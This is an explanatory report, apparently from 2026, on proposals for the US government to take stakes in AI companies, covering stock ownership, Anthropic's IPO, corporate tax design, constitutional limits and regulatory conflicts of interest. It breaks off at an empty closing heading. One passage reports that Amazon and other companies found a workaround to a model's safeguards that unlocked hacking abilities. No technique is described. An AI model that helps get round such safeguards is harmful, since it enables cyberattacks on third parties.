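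Growth also reaches most people through their pay, but workers' share of the country's income was drifting down for decades before AI chatbots came into use. AI therefore didn't start the decline, and nobody can yet say whether it is adding to it. Whatever its cause, the decline weakens Bloomberg's argument. Workers can still gain if the economy grows fast enough, but a larger share of each year's growth goes to people who own assets.

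### Who owns American stock

The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances found that about 58% of American families owned stock, but only about 21% owned shares directly. The other stock-owning families held theirs through funds and retirement accounts.

Stock ownership is extremely unequal. The Federal Reserve estimates that in 2025 the richest tenth of households held about 87% of households' stock and mutual fund shares, and the bottom half held about 1%. Gains from rising share prices would be split in about the same proportions. These estimates leave out 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many employers offer, where ownership is somewhat more even.

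Ordinary savers come to own shares in a new AI company mainly through index funds. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, called an index, usually in proportion to each company's size. When a company joins the index, the fund has to buy its shares. If those shares rise in price, they add to the value of each saver's account.

Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on December 21. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) credits new rules that let big companies in within weeks of an IPO. Investment products with more than $800 billion follow the index. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reported that these products would buy about $6 billion of Anthropic stock. At that rate, someone with $10,000 in such a fund would own about $75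 of Anthropic. JPMorgan's estimate of more than $12 billion, cited by the technology writer Michael Parekh, would raise that to about $150.

Many retirement savers will have to wait longer. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) reported that Anthropic probably can't join the S&P 500, which many of the largest funds follow, before late 2027. Parekh also complains that index funds have to buy shares at any price, which exposes savers to a company's overvaluation as much as to its success.

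Pension funds pass on gains differently. In a traditional pension, an employer promises a fixed monthly payment, so a good year in the stock market doesn't make a retired teacher's check larger. It reduces what the employer, or the taxpayers behind a public employer, must pay in later. This still benefits the public, but few of the people it helps would notice.

### Anthropic's IPO and the gains that came before it

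Two of the three companies most often named in this debate have gone public. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June, shortly before Bloomberg's column. In November, after the column, Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, and sold another $26 billion of stock privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026).

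OpenAI is still private. In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). EconoTimes reported on December 1 that the company was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). It had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it hoped. Even at the lower valuation, OpenAI would be worth almost $400 billion more than in March, and most Americans would have had no chance to buy a share.

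The same thing happened at Anthropic on a larger scale. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025. By the day after its shares began trading, it was worth around $1.1 trillion, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some of that increase was new money from investors, but most of it came from existing shares rising in value.

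Those people were mainly insiders. The seven founders' shares were worth about $142 billion in total. Employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy stock at an average price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other shares or rights to shares. Cameron (2026) valued these holdings at close to $250 billion in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Sound Ventures, a venture capital firm, had turned $435 million into about $7 billion.

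A successful company is already expensive by the time the public can buy its shares, because a private company can generally sell shares only to wealthy individuals and professional investors. It also pays early employees partly in stock because it has little cash. These investors and employees take the risk that the company will fail, as most startups do, and they profit if it succeeds.

The public owned part of Anthropic before its IPO, through companies that were already publicly traded. Fortune (2026) estimated Amazon's stake at a percentage in the mid-to-high teens and reported that Google owned about 14%. Their stakes were worth about $316 billion after the IPO, more than twice as much as the founders' stakes. Almost every broad index fund owns Amazon and Google, so tens of millions of savers shared in the early gains, though as unequally as they share in other stock gains.

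Buyers in the IPO got a small part of the company, about 9% if the $1.1 trillion valuation is the right base. *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which probably counts shares that employees have the right to receive later. On that base, the figure is closer to 6%. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that up to 20% of the shares on offer were for individual investors, which would be at most about $19 billion.

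Individuals who did not get those shares and bought when trading opened had a worse start. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the opening price as $111.50, which was 34% above the offer price. By the following afternoon the stock had fallen about 24%, to $85. It had risen strongly again by early December.

Existing owners sold only about 2% of the shares in Anthropic's IPO, nearly all of them the founders', and the money from the rest went to the company. So David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs, whom Cameron quotes, wasn't quite fair in calling the IPO a "cashout for Wall Street". But an IPO spreads risk as well as wealth. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge. Bloomberg wrote that "profits"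 would be diffused, but so far Anthropic's new shareholders have only a chance of profits later.

### Using AI and owning it

Supporters of public ownership can accept the consumer surplus estimates and still disagree with Bloomberg, because a user has no claim on the wealth that AI creates. If a company raises its prices or withdraws its free version, users benefit less, while owners gain if the decision makes the company more profitable.

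The difference matters most to people whose work AI can do. Suppose a paralegal earns $5,000 a month and, like the typical user in the survey, values chatbots at $11 a month. If the law firm replaces the paralegal with AI, the paralegal loses the salary but keeps the $11 benefit. The firm and the AI company divide most of that salary, unless competition forces the firm to charge its clients less.

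Bloomberg could reply that societies have always shared in new technology this way. People who bought refrigerators gained a great deal without owning the manufacturers and, judging by Nordhaus's 3%, got most of the benefit. Displaced workers usually found other jobs, often better ones. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI will follow the same pattern. Wages and cheap products will spread the gains as before if AI mostly makes workers more productive, but if it mostly replaces them, people will need some other source of income, which cheap chatbots won't provide.

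Sanders also argues that AI companies built their models on the public's work, an argument that doesn't depend on what happens to jobs. Writers and programmers whose work the companies copied have their own claim to payment, but justifying a public fund requires the broader argument that models learn language, science and common sense from shared knowledge that no individual created.

That broader claim is hard to limit to AI. Doctors, engineers and newspaper columnists also make their living from knowledge they inherited for free, and nobody proposes to take half of their income for that reason. AI companies differ in scale, since they copied a large part of what people have written and can sell the result in competition with the writers. That is a good reason to think they owe the public something, but it doesn't show that they should pay in shares rather than money, or that free access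 to chatbots doesn't count as part of the payment.

Bloomberg is therefore right that many Americans already benefit from AI, though mainly as users rather than owners. More than half of American adults under 65 use generative AI, and many of them get more value from it than a 5% government stake would pay them. His forecast of growth and jobs may come true, but the evidence so far doesn't establish it, and young workers may already be losing out. His claim about IPOs is the weakest, because IPOs come after much of the gain has been made and mostly benefit households that are already rich.

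### Schrager's case against a government stake

Even if most people have no real share in AI's wealth, that alone doesn't mean the government should buy one for them. Schrager, an economist who writes for Bloomberg Opinion, accepts that AI will probably worsen inequality but argues that AI stock is a bad investment for the United States in particular.

Schrager's main point is that the government already profits when AI succeeds. It taxes the companies, their employees and their shareholders, and it collects more from every other industry that AI makes more productive. She writes that the government "is already long AI because it is long GDP growth", meaning that it gains from AI because it gains when GDP rises. Buying AI shares would add to the government's existing bet on AI. If AI disappointed, tax revenue and the fund would fall together, just when the government most needed money. Schrager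 suggests that it would do better to buy assets that gain when AI does badly, such as call centers or organic farms.

She also objects that the United States, unlike Norway, would be betting with borrowed money.

This is a strong argument against Vance's version, in which the government pays for its shares. It applies less directly to OpenAI's offer or Sanders's bill, because the government would pay nothing under either. But a government that held $42.6 billion of OpenAI stock could sell it and pay down debt, so keeping it would in effect be investing borrowed money. Schrager's reasoning suggests that the government should accept the shares and sell them quickly, which is close to the diversified fund that OpenAI described in April.

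Her claim that a stake doubles the existing bet also assumes that tax revenue and AI profits rise together. They would if AI made most workers more productive. But the federal government gets much more of its revenue from taxes on wages than from taxes on corporate profits. If AI companies grew rich by replacing workers, their shares would rise while taxable wages fell, and the stake would work as insurance. AI stock would also insure the paralegal, who has far more to lose from AI's success than the Treasury does. Schrager's rule is to bet on whatever does well when the rest of one's income does badly, which means the paralegal should own AI stock.

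## Taxing AI companies instead of owning them

Schrager points out that the government already profits from AI through taxes. If AI companies "aren't paying into the public fisc", Mike Bloomberg writes, the government should "fix the tax code" rather than take shares. He doesn't say how. Some taxes would give the government almost exactly what a stake would, and others would bring in money much sooner or much later.

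### How a tax can work like a share

Economists usually trace the link between taxing a company and owning part of it to a 1948 essay by E. Cary Brown. The link holds for a cash-flow tax, which applies to the money a company takes in minus the money it spends. The company deducts each investment in full in the year it makes it. If that leaves a loss, the government pays the company the tax rate times the loss. Such a tax at rate *t* gives the government the same return as buying a nonvoting stake of size *t*.

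Suppose a company invests 100 and later earns 200. Under a 20% cash-flow tax, the company deducts the 100 and gets 20 back, so its owners have put in 80 and the government 20. When the 200 arrives, the company pays 40 in tax and the owners keep 160, so both the owners and the government have doubled their money.

Now suppose there is no tax, and the government buys a 20% nonvoting stake for 20 while the other owners put in 80. When the company pays out the 200, the government gets 40 and the others get 160. The numbers also match if the investment goes badly.

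| The company earns | Government puts in | Government gets | Owners put in | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

More generally, if the company invests *I* and earns *R*, the owners put in (1 − *t*)*I* and receive (1 − *t*)*R*. They get back *R*/*I* per dollar with or without the tax, so an investment worth making before the tax is still worth making after it. The government gains only if the company earns more on the government's share of the investment than the government could have earned elsewhere, so a cash-flow tax is a tax on unusually high profits.

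All this assumes that the government pays for its share, which it wouldn't under OpenAI's offer or Sanders's bill. If a company has already invested its 100 when the government takes a free 20% stake, the government puts in nothing and gets 40 of the 200 that the investment returns. A new cash-flow tax would treat old investments the same way, because the company would owe tax on the 200 without having deducted the 100.

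The cash-flow tax would refund 20% of each new investment, while Sanders's bill would take half of every later share issue and contribute nothing. The idea behind the bill comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, a 2025 article in the *Columbia Journal of Tax Law* by two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. They accept that a tax paid in stock would reduce investment in AI but consider AI's harms the greater problem.

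The existing corporate tax already gives the government a bigger claim on AI profits than a 5% stake would. Suppose OpenAI earns $50 billion a year in taxable profit. At the current 21% rate, it would owe $10.5 billion, and a 5% shareholder's portion of the remaining profit would be about $2 billion. Congress could collect the same amount by raising the company's tax rate from 21% to about 25%. Matching Sanders's 50% stake would require a rate of about 60%, higher than the ordinary US corporate rate has ever been.

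### Where a tax and a share differ

Like a cash-flow tax, the US corporate tax lets companies deduct most equipment and domestic research immediately. But the government doesn't refund losses, so a company with a loss can only save the deduction for a year when it has profits.

Suppose the investment of 100 has an even chance of returning 200 or nothing, so that without a tax the owners would break even on average. Under a 20% tax with no refund for losses, they pay 20 on their profit of 100 if they succeed and keep 180. If they fail, they lose the 100. On average they get back 90, so the investment is no longer worth making. A company like Google can avoid this problem by deducting a failed project's losses from its other profits, but a startup has no other profits. Bloomberg worries that government ownership would help big companies keep startups out, and a tax without refunds also gives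 big companies an advantage.

How much tax a company owes also depends on where it reports its profits. A company can transfer the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay the subsidiary to use them. That can lower its US tax, but a shareholder in the parent company still owns part of the subsidiary. Bearer-Friend and Polcz count this as an advantage of stock. They also point out that Tesla paid almost no federal income tax on more than $11 billion of income over three years.

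CEPR, a progressive economic think tank in Washington, opposes an AI wealth fund but would replace the corporate income tax with nonvoting shares. Each corporation would give the government a percentage of its stock equal to the tax rate, either 21% or a higher rate chosen by Congress, and the government would get the same dividends and share buybacks as other shareholders. Accountants could then hardly reduce the government's payout without reducing every other shareholder's. One disadvantage is that a profitable company, which normally owes tax every year, can put off paying dividends for decades, though CEPR sees "no obvious downside" to the plan.

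Tax on rising share prices can come due even later. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) points out that investors owe nothing on a gain until they sell. Anthropic's seven founders would owe up to about $34 billion in federal tax if they sold all their shares at the $142 billion they were worth after the IPO. If they kept the shares until they died, under current law their heirs could sell without paying tax on gains from the founders' lifetimes. A government stake would grow with the share price whether or not the founders sold, though the government would also have to sell to get cash.

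Congress can change a tax more easily than it can change what a share is worth. In 2017 it cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21%, which reduced the government's claim on each dollar of profit by two-fifths. Government shares are not permanent either. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn in a later article, *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, that this administration or the next could, without consulting the public, undo a stake negotiated by contract.

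The last difference is that no tax, however high, comes with votes, and votes are Wilkins and Tucker's main reason for wanting public ownership.

### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, The Next Web reported in November. It spent more than $2 for each dollar of revenue, leaving an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That was about twice the roughly $5 billion it had expected to lose in all of 2024, and more than three-quarters of the $14 billion loss it had projected in internal documents for all of 2026.

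A tax on profits would raise nothing from OpenAI now, whether the rate was 21% or 60%. A 5% stake wouldn't bring in dividends either, because the company has no profits to distribute. Under a full cash-flow tax, the Treasury would owe OpenAI a refund of roughly $2.3 billion for the third quarter at a 21% rate. Congress seems unlikely to approve such refunds, but a tax needs them to work like a share.

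OpenAI's losses would also reduce its taxes for years after it became profitable. Companies can carry losses forward indefinitely and use them to cancel up to 80% of their taxable income each year. If OpenAI had built up $60 billion in losses and then earned $20 billion a year, it would pay tax on only $4 billion a year for almost four years. Its annual tax bill would be $840 million instead of $4.2 billion.

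The government already taxes OpenAI's employees and its profitable suppliers, such as chipmakers. But Bloomberg's remedy is aimed at AI companies that don't pay enough tax themselves, and a company with heavy losses may pay little for years even under a well-designed profits tax.

Stock lets the government collect money earlier than a tax would, because the share price already reflects the profits investors expect. At OpenAI's March valuation, the government could in principle have sold a 5% stake for $42.6 billion. OpenAI would need to earn about $203 billion in taxable profit to pay that much in corporate tax.

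### Tax proposals from 2025 and 2026

The simplest of the many proposals Bloomberg could have chosen would raise taxes on profits and investment gains in general. Bunn and Muresianu, in *Will the AI Apocalypse Come for the Tax Code?*, list ideas from the billionaires John Arnold and Mark Cuban, including taxing income from work at a lower rate than income from capital. This would reduce the tax advantage of replacing an employee with software. The usual objection is that higher taxes on capital also discourage investments that would make workers more productive and better paid.

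ITEP wants to reform capital gains taxes, which it expects to matter more as AI enriches a small group of investors. One way would be to tax gains every year, even on unsold shares. The main objection is that owners may not have the cash to pay. The Washington Examiner's *Where's the line?* gives the example of Elon Musk, who would have owed tax every year on SpaceX shares that he couldn't easily sell before the company's IPO.

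Several Democrats would tax what AI companies use instead of what they earn, which would bring in money even while the companies were losing it:

- Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts proposes taxing AI companies partly on the energy their data centers consume and investing the money in workers, according to Fortune (2026).
- Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon would limit tax breaks for new data centers and add an excise tax, a tax on a particular product or activity. Some of the revenue would help workers who lose their jobs to AI.
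- Others have proposed a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Schneier on Security, which prefers taxes to Sanders's fund, expects a token tax to have much the same effect as Warren's energy tax.

Taxes on AI use can make useful investments more expensive. The economist Anton Korinek, who has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, distinguishes between AI that people consume and AI that businesses use to produce something else. A token tax on a chatbot subscription works like a sales tax, but the same tax on AI used in a drug company's research raises the cost of developing medicines. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that a high excise tax could disadvantage American AI companies against foreign ones. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that usually favors lower taxes, also opposes an AI excise tax and notes that such taxes typically raise small and unsteady amounts of revenue.

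Another group of proposals would tax the AI industry's profits, or only profits above a normal level. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wants the industry to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund". He mentions taxes on its profits or revenues but hasn't settled on one. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, list windfall profits taxes among the ideas under discussion and complain that lawmakers are debating which tax to use before deciding what they want it to achieve. A tax on excess profits does the least to discourage investment, but officials have to decide what level of profit is normal, and a company with no profits owes nothing.

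The Swiss tax scholar Xavier Oberson would go further and eventually make AI systems taxpayers themselves. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, he compares this to taxing corporations, which are also legal inventions. One version would tax an AI system's owner on the salary a person would have earned for the same work. Bearer-Friend and Polcz object that it's unclear how to divide a single language model into separate taxpayers.

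Bloomberg probably didn't have a tax on AI use in mind. Less than three months before his column, his company published an editorial, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026), that opposed new taxes on AI services and investments. A tax on profits fits better with his hopes for investment and growth, but for now it would raise little from companies like OpenAI. If he wants money from them soon, he would have to accept a tax on their use of AI or on their owners' unrealized gains.

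### Whether Congress can collect a tax in stock

Congress can clearly tax corporate profits in cash. It is much less certain that Congress could make AI companies pay in stock, because the Constitution sets different rules for direct and indirect taxes. Congress has to apportion direct taxes among the states by population, according to the Supreme Court's summary in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Upholds Mandatory Repatriation Tax in Moore*. Indirect taxes, such as excises, only have to be uniform across the country.

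Apportionment would make a tax on AI companies almost impossible. If Congress wanted to raise $100 billion, Vermont, which has about 0.2% of the population and no large AI company, would have to supply about $200 million. California would supply only about $12 billion, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, lets Congress tax income without apportionment. But Sanders's tax isn't on income, since a company would owe half its stock even if it had never made a profit. The bill calls the tax an excise on "systemically important AI activity", according to the American Action Forum.

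A court might not accept that label. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede in a footnote that their tax could count as an excise but is "likely to be viewed as a property tax" in its economic effect. Another tax scholar, Glogower (2024), argues that courts should read the apportionment rule narrowly because it was never meant to obstruct the taxing power. He warns that a broad reading would shield the rich from taxation. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, disagrees, citing historical research that direct taxes originally included taxes on wealth used in business. On that reading, a tax on a company's stock would probably have to be apportioned.

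The Supreme Court's most recent major decision on the subject, *Moore v. United States* (2024), leaves the question open. Charles and Kathleen Moore owned shares in KisanKraft, a foreign company that had kept its profits instead of paying dividends. A 2017 law taxed American shareholders once on such profits, and the Moores paid $14,729. They argued that they had received no income, so the tax was on their property and Congress had to apportion it.

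The Court upheld the tax because KisanKraft itself had realized the income, and Congress could treat that income as belonging to the shareholders. It did not decide whether Congress can tax a gain that nobody has realized, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires “Realization” to Tax Income* (2024) explains. Thomas (2024), joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch in a dissent in *Moore v. United States*, argued that income includes only what the taxpayer has realized. The realization question matters most for an annual tax on rising share prices. Sanders's tax doesn't depend on a gain at all, so it would still need another justification even if Thomas were wrong.

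The second constitutional problem is the Fifth Amendment's takings clause, which bars the government from taking private property without "just compensation". The law professor Ilya Somin raised this problem on June 5, before Sanders released his text, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026). Somin thinks calling the plan a tax doesn't solve the problem, because if it did, the government could seize half of anyone's house the same way. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Court found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box. He also argues that a tax doesn't normally transfer control, which is one of Sanders's main aims.

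Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that issuing new shares would make the existing ones worth less but wouldn't confiscate them. They also cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to rebuild oyster beds. The case shows that a government can collect a tax in something other than money. But the apportionment rule didn't come up, because it applies only to Congress and Maryland is a state. The case also didn't involve a tax that would give the government votes in a company.

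Bearer-Friend and Polcz see the hardest part of the takings question as whether shares are "fungible", meaning interchangeable, like dollar bills. Some courts and scholars use fungibility to distinguish a tax from a taking. The professors argue that investors treat publicly traded stock almost like cash, but acknowledge that no court has tested the point. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, which helps their argument. OpenAI's do not, which makes them harder to compare with cash, and special founders' shares with extra votes are harder still.

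If a court ruled that the plan was a taking, the government would have to pay for the shares. That could cost taxpayers about $7 trillion, based on the value Sanders's office gives for the fund. A truly voluntary gift like the one OpenAI offered would avoid both constitutional problems.

### Avi-Yonah's case for control

In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, supports government involvement in AI companies but doubts that shares would raise much money. The companies rarely pay dividends, so he expects that the government would have to sell its shares to get cash and would eventually have none left. The government could collect more shares each year, but that would be an odd tax in years when the companies made no profit, and it might leave the private owners with almost nothing.

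Bearer-Friend and Polcz are more optimistic. They argue that a fund that owns half of a company could regularly sell some shares without losing its influence, and could also borrow against the rest. But selling shares would leave the fund with less than half the votes, and Sanders's bill bars payouts that require selling.

Avi-Yonah is less worried about losses than many critics of government shareholding. The Treasury doesn't have to sell when the price falls, and it already shares in corporate losses by letting companies deduct them from later profits. He worries more about politics. If an AI system caused serious harm, voters might blame the government for failing to stop it, a risk an ordinary pension fund doesn't face.

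Avi-Yonah thinks the best reason for the government to own shares in AI companies is to regulate them. He therefore wants it to hold a golden share in the leading firms, like the one it has in U.S. Steel, and thinks Bearer-Friend and Polcz's proposal would give it too little control. CEPR wants the government's shares to bring in money but carry no votes, because it expects Trump to use any votes to reward friends and donors.

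Taxes can't settle that disagreement, because it is about power rather than revenue. But Avi-Yonah also suggests that the government may need to treat AI companies as public utilities, as it did with railroads and electricity suppliers. Officials could then set the companies' prices and supervise them without owning stock.

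## Government as shareholder and regulator at once

Bloomberg's third argument is that when the government becomes a shareholder in the companies it regulates, "regulation is corrupted", but he doesn't explain how. If officials instead regulated AI companies as public utilities, as Avi-Yonah suggests, the government would have power over the companies without having money invested in them.

### How a stake could weaken a safety rule

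Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a technology policy nonprofit, told NOTUS that a government with shares in AI companies might become "less willing to impose, or enforce, safety rules" because the rules could reduce the value of its investment.

Axios used the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. Suppose officials are considering a rule requiring the company to test each new model for six months before release, and investors expect the delay to cut the company's value by 10%.

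1. The company loses $300 billion in value.
2. The government's stake falls from $60 billion to $54 billion, so the state loses $6 billion.
3. Officials who answer for that loss have a reason to weaken the rule, postpone it or enforce it lightly.

With a 5% stake the state would lose $15 billion, and with half the company it would lose $150 billion.

The sequence can fail at several points. Some safety rules raise a company's value, because preventing a disaster also protects shareholders from lawsuits and lost customers. The official who drafts the rule may also never think about the shares, since a $6 billion loss is less than a thousandth of annual federal spending and would not reduce the official's salary. Pressure would more likely come from a Treasury secretary or a president who had boasted about the investment.

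The pressure would not always make rules worse. The $300 billion is a real cost whoever owns the shares, and a careful regulator would weigh it against the harm the rule prevents. If regulators usually give such costs too little weight, a stake would be a reason to give them more. The stake makes rules worse when officials have already weighed the full cost and then count the government's $6 billion again because it appears in their own accounts.

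### The interest the government already has through taxes

The corporate tax already gives the government a share of AI companies' profits, and Avi-Yonah cites the economist Dean Baker, who describes this as a partnership. If this partnership doesn't corrupt regulators, a 2% stake might not either.

The government's tax interest is much larger than most of the stakes under discussion. Share prices reflect the after-tax profits investors expect. If the company in the example loses $300 billion of after-tax profits, its profits before the 21% tax must have fallen by about $380 billion, and the Treasury loses the other $80 billion.

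| Government's stake | Loss on shares | Lost corporate tax | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| 2% | $6 billion | $80 billion | $86 billion |
| 5% | $15 billion | $80 billion | $95 billion |
| 50% | $150 billion | $80 billion | $230 billion |

A 2% stake adds less than a tenth to the financial interest the government already has, and a 5% stake about a fifth. The 50% stake in Sanders's bill would nearly triple that interest. The $80 billion tax figure is probably too high, since companies can report profits abroad or deduct past losses, but even if the Treasury collected only a quarter of that amount, its tax interest would still be worth more than a 5% stake.

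The government already has a financial interest in AI companies because it taxes their profits, but owning shares would give it a somewhat different motive. Suppose officials restrict one company's model and its customers switch to a rival. The rival's profits rise, and the Treasury collects much of the lost tax from the rival. It doesn't recover its losses on the first company's shares unless it also owns part of the rival. Taxes therefore give the government an interest in the whole industry, and a stake in OpenAI alone would add an interest in that one company. Altman's proposal that every leading lab contribute the same percentage would remove much of that difference.

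Losses on shares are also easier to see than lost taxes. Anyone can look up the price of a listed stock, but the taxes would have arrived over decades, and nobody could say exactly how much of them a safety rule had cost. Trump talks about what the government has made on Intel, and a president who does that may care more about a $6 billion fall in a stock than about $80 billion in lost future taxes.

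### How regulators treat public and private polluters

Pollution control provides some evidence on how regulators treat publicly owned bodies. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2015), Konisky and Teodoro compared how often public and private facilities broke two federal environmental laws and how severely regulators punished them.

For the Clean Air Act, the researchers used Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of the utilities. The researchers chose these industries because a public hospital does much the same work as a private one. They adjusted for other differences, including past violations, the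 state, and the income and unemployment rate of the surrounding county.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water testing and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
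| Any penalty for clean air violators | 1% less likely | No |
| A fine for clean air violators | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against drinking water violators | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these differences are smaller than they sound. The 20% increase in high-priority air violations means that about one more facility in every hundred has such a violation in a given year. When Konisky and Teodoro looked at every type of large air polluter instead of just power plants and hospitals, public facilities still broke the rules more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

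The findings on punishment matter more for Bloomberg's argument, but they are also weaker than the findings on violations. Of the three results on how regulators responded, only the one on fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro still give the drinking water result some weight because they had records for nearly every facility, not a sample. The 3% also appears to be a difference in percentage points, so the relative difference may be larger than 3%.

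Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec had concluded in a 2008 study that ownership made little difference to whether water systems followed the rules. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's numbers contain several differences by ownership, which broadly agree with their own results.

The results fit Bloomberg's conclusion, but not the mechanism in the worked example. The EPA owns no part of a city's waterworks and gains nothing from its profits. Konisky and Teodoro attribute the leniency to politics. A fine on a public hospital takes money from the same public the regulator serves, and no regulator can realistically close a town's only water supplier. Public bodies also have political allies who can help them escape penalties. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of court and administrative decisions over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam,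 then got Congress to exempt the dam.

How far this applies to AI depends on the size of the stake. Governments ran nearly all the public facilities in the study outright, whereas private investors would still own 95% of OpenAI if the government accepted the company's offer of a 5% stake. If regulators then fined OpenAI $1 billion, the government would bear $50 million of the cost as a shareholder. Under Sanders's bill, the same fine would be much more like fining a public hospital, because the public fund would bear $500 million of the cost and a federal commission would have largely chosen the company's directors.

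The study contains few cases of federal officials regulating federal property, which would be the closest match to government ownership of AI companies. Only 15 of the power plants and 49 of the hospitals were federal, and the results on punishment were mixed when Konisky and Teodoro separated the levels of government. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky also warned against treating the findings as a simple case for private ownership, because privatization can bring its own problems, such as a loss of accountability.

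### The Anthropic export controls and the GPT-5.6 delay

In June 2026 the federal government restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, although it owned shares in neither.

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share an underlying system, but Fable, the version for general use, has much stronger safeguards against helping hackers. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

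The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Accounts differ on how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that older and weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the technique and promised officials earlier access to future models.

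Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, which handle cybersecurity and science policy, asked the company to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Altman about the model on June 24 and reportedly warned against releasing it without approval.

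On June 26 OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT‑5.6. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It released the model to everyone on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

News of OpenAI's 5% offer came out between those two dates, on July 2, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* put the offer and the delay side by side. The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI was trading shares for permission to release GPT-5.6, though the timing makes that easy to suspect. Altman had first proposed a stake more than a year earlier. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported on June 26, before the offer became public, that OpenAI expected a broad release within weeks and that the government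 supported the plan unless further testing raised concerns. Anthropic, which was not discussing equity with the administration, got its models back a week before GPT-5.6 reached the public.

On June 5, Trump spoke warmly about giving the public "pieces" of AI companies. A week later, his administration forced one of them to withdraw its best product. The restrictions show that an administration interested in AI stocks would still act against AI companies. They can't show whether the government would go easy on a company it partly owned, because it wasn't a shareholder.

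When the offer became public, Axios pointed out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a "vested interest" in whether to limit one of the company's models. At the time, officials were deciding whether to limit GPT-5.6. If a delay had cut OpenAI's value by 1%, a 5% government stake would have lost about $426 million in value.

The same officials would have managed the government's shares in AI companies and regulated those companies. Mueller reported that Trump had put Lutnick in charge of the export controls on Anthropic. Lutnick also wanted a sovereign wealth fund to hold any AI shares and had negotiated government stakes in other industries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, had been heavily involved in the order that set up the government's review of new models.

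Whether the restrictions did the companies lasting financial harm is less clear. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that the risk of the government turning off Anthropic's models "whenever it sees fit" could hinder its IPO. But investors valued the company at $965 billion in May and at about $1.1 trillion after the IPO in November. Many other things changed in between, so the increase doesn't show that the shutdown cost nothing, but it does suggest that a shareholder may have less to fear from a short restriction than from a permanent rule.

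### What the government can do now

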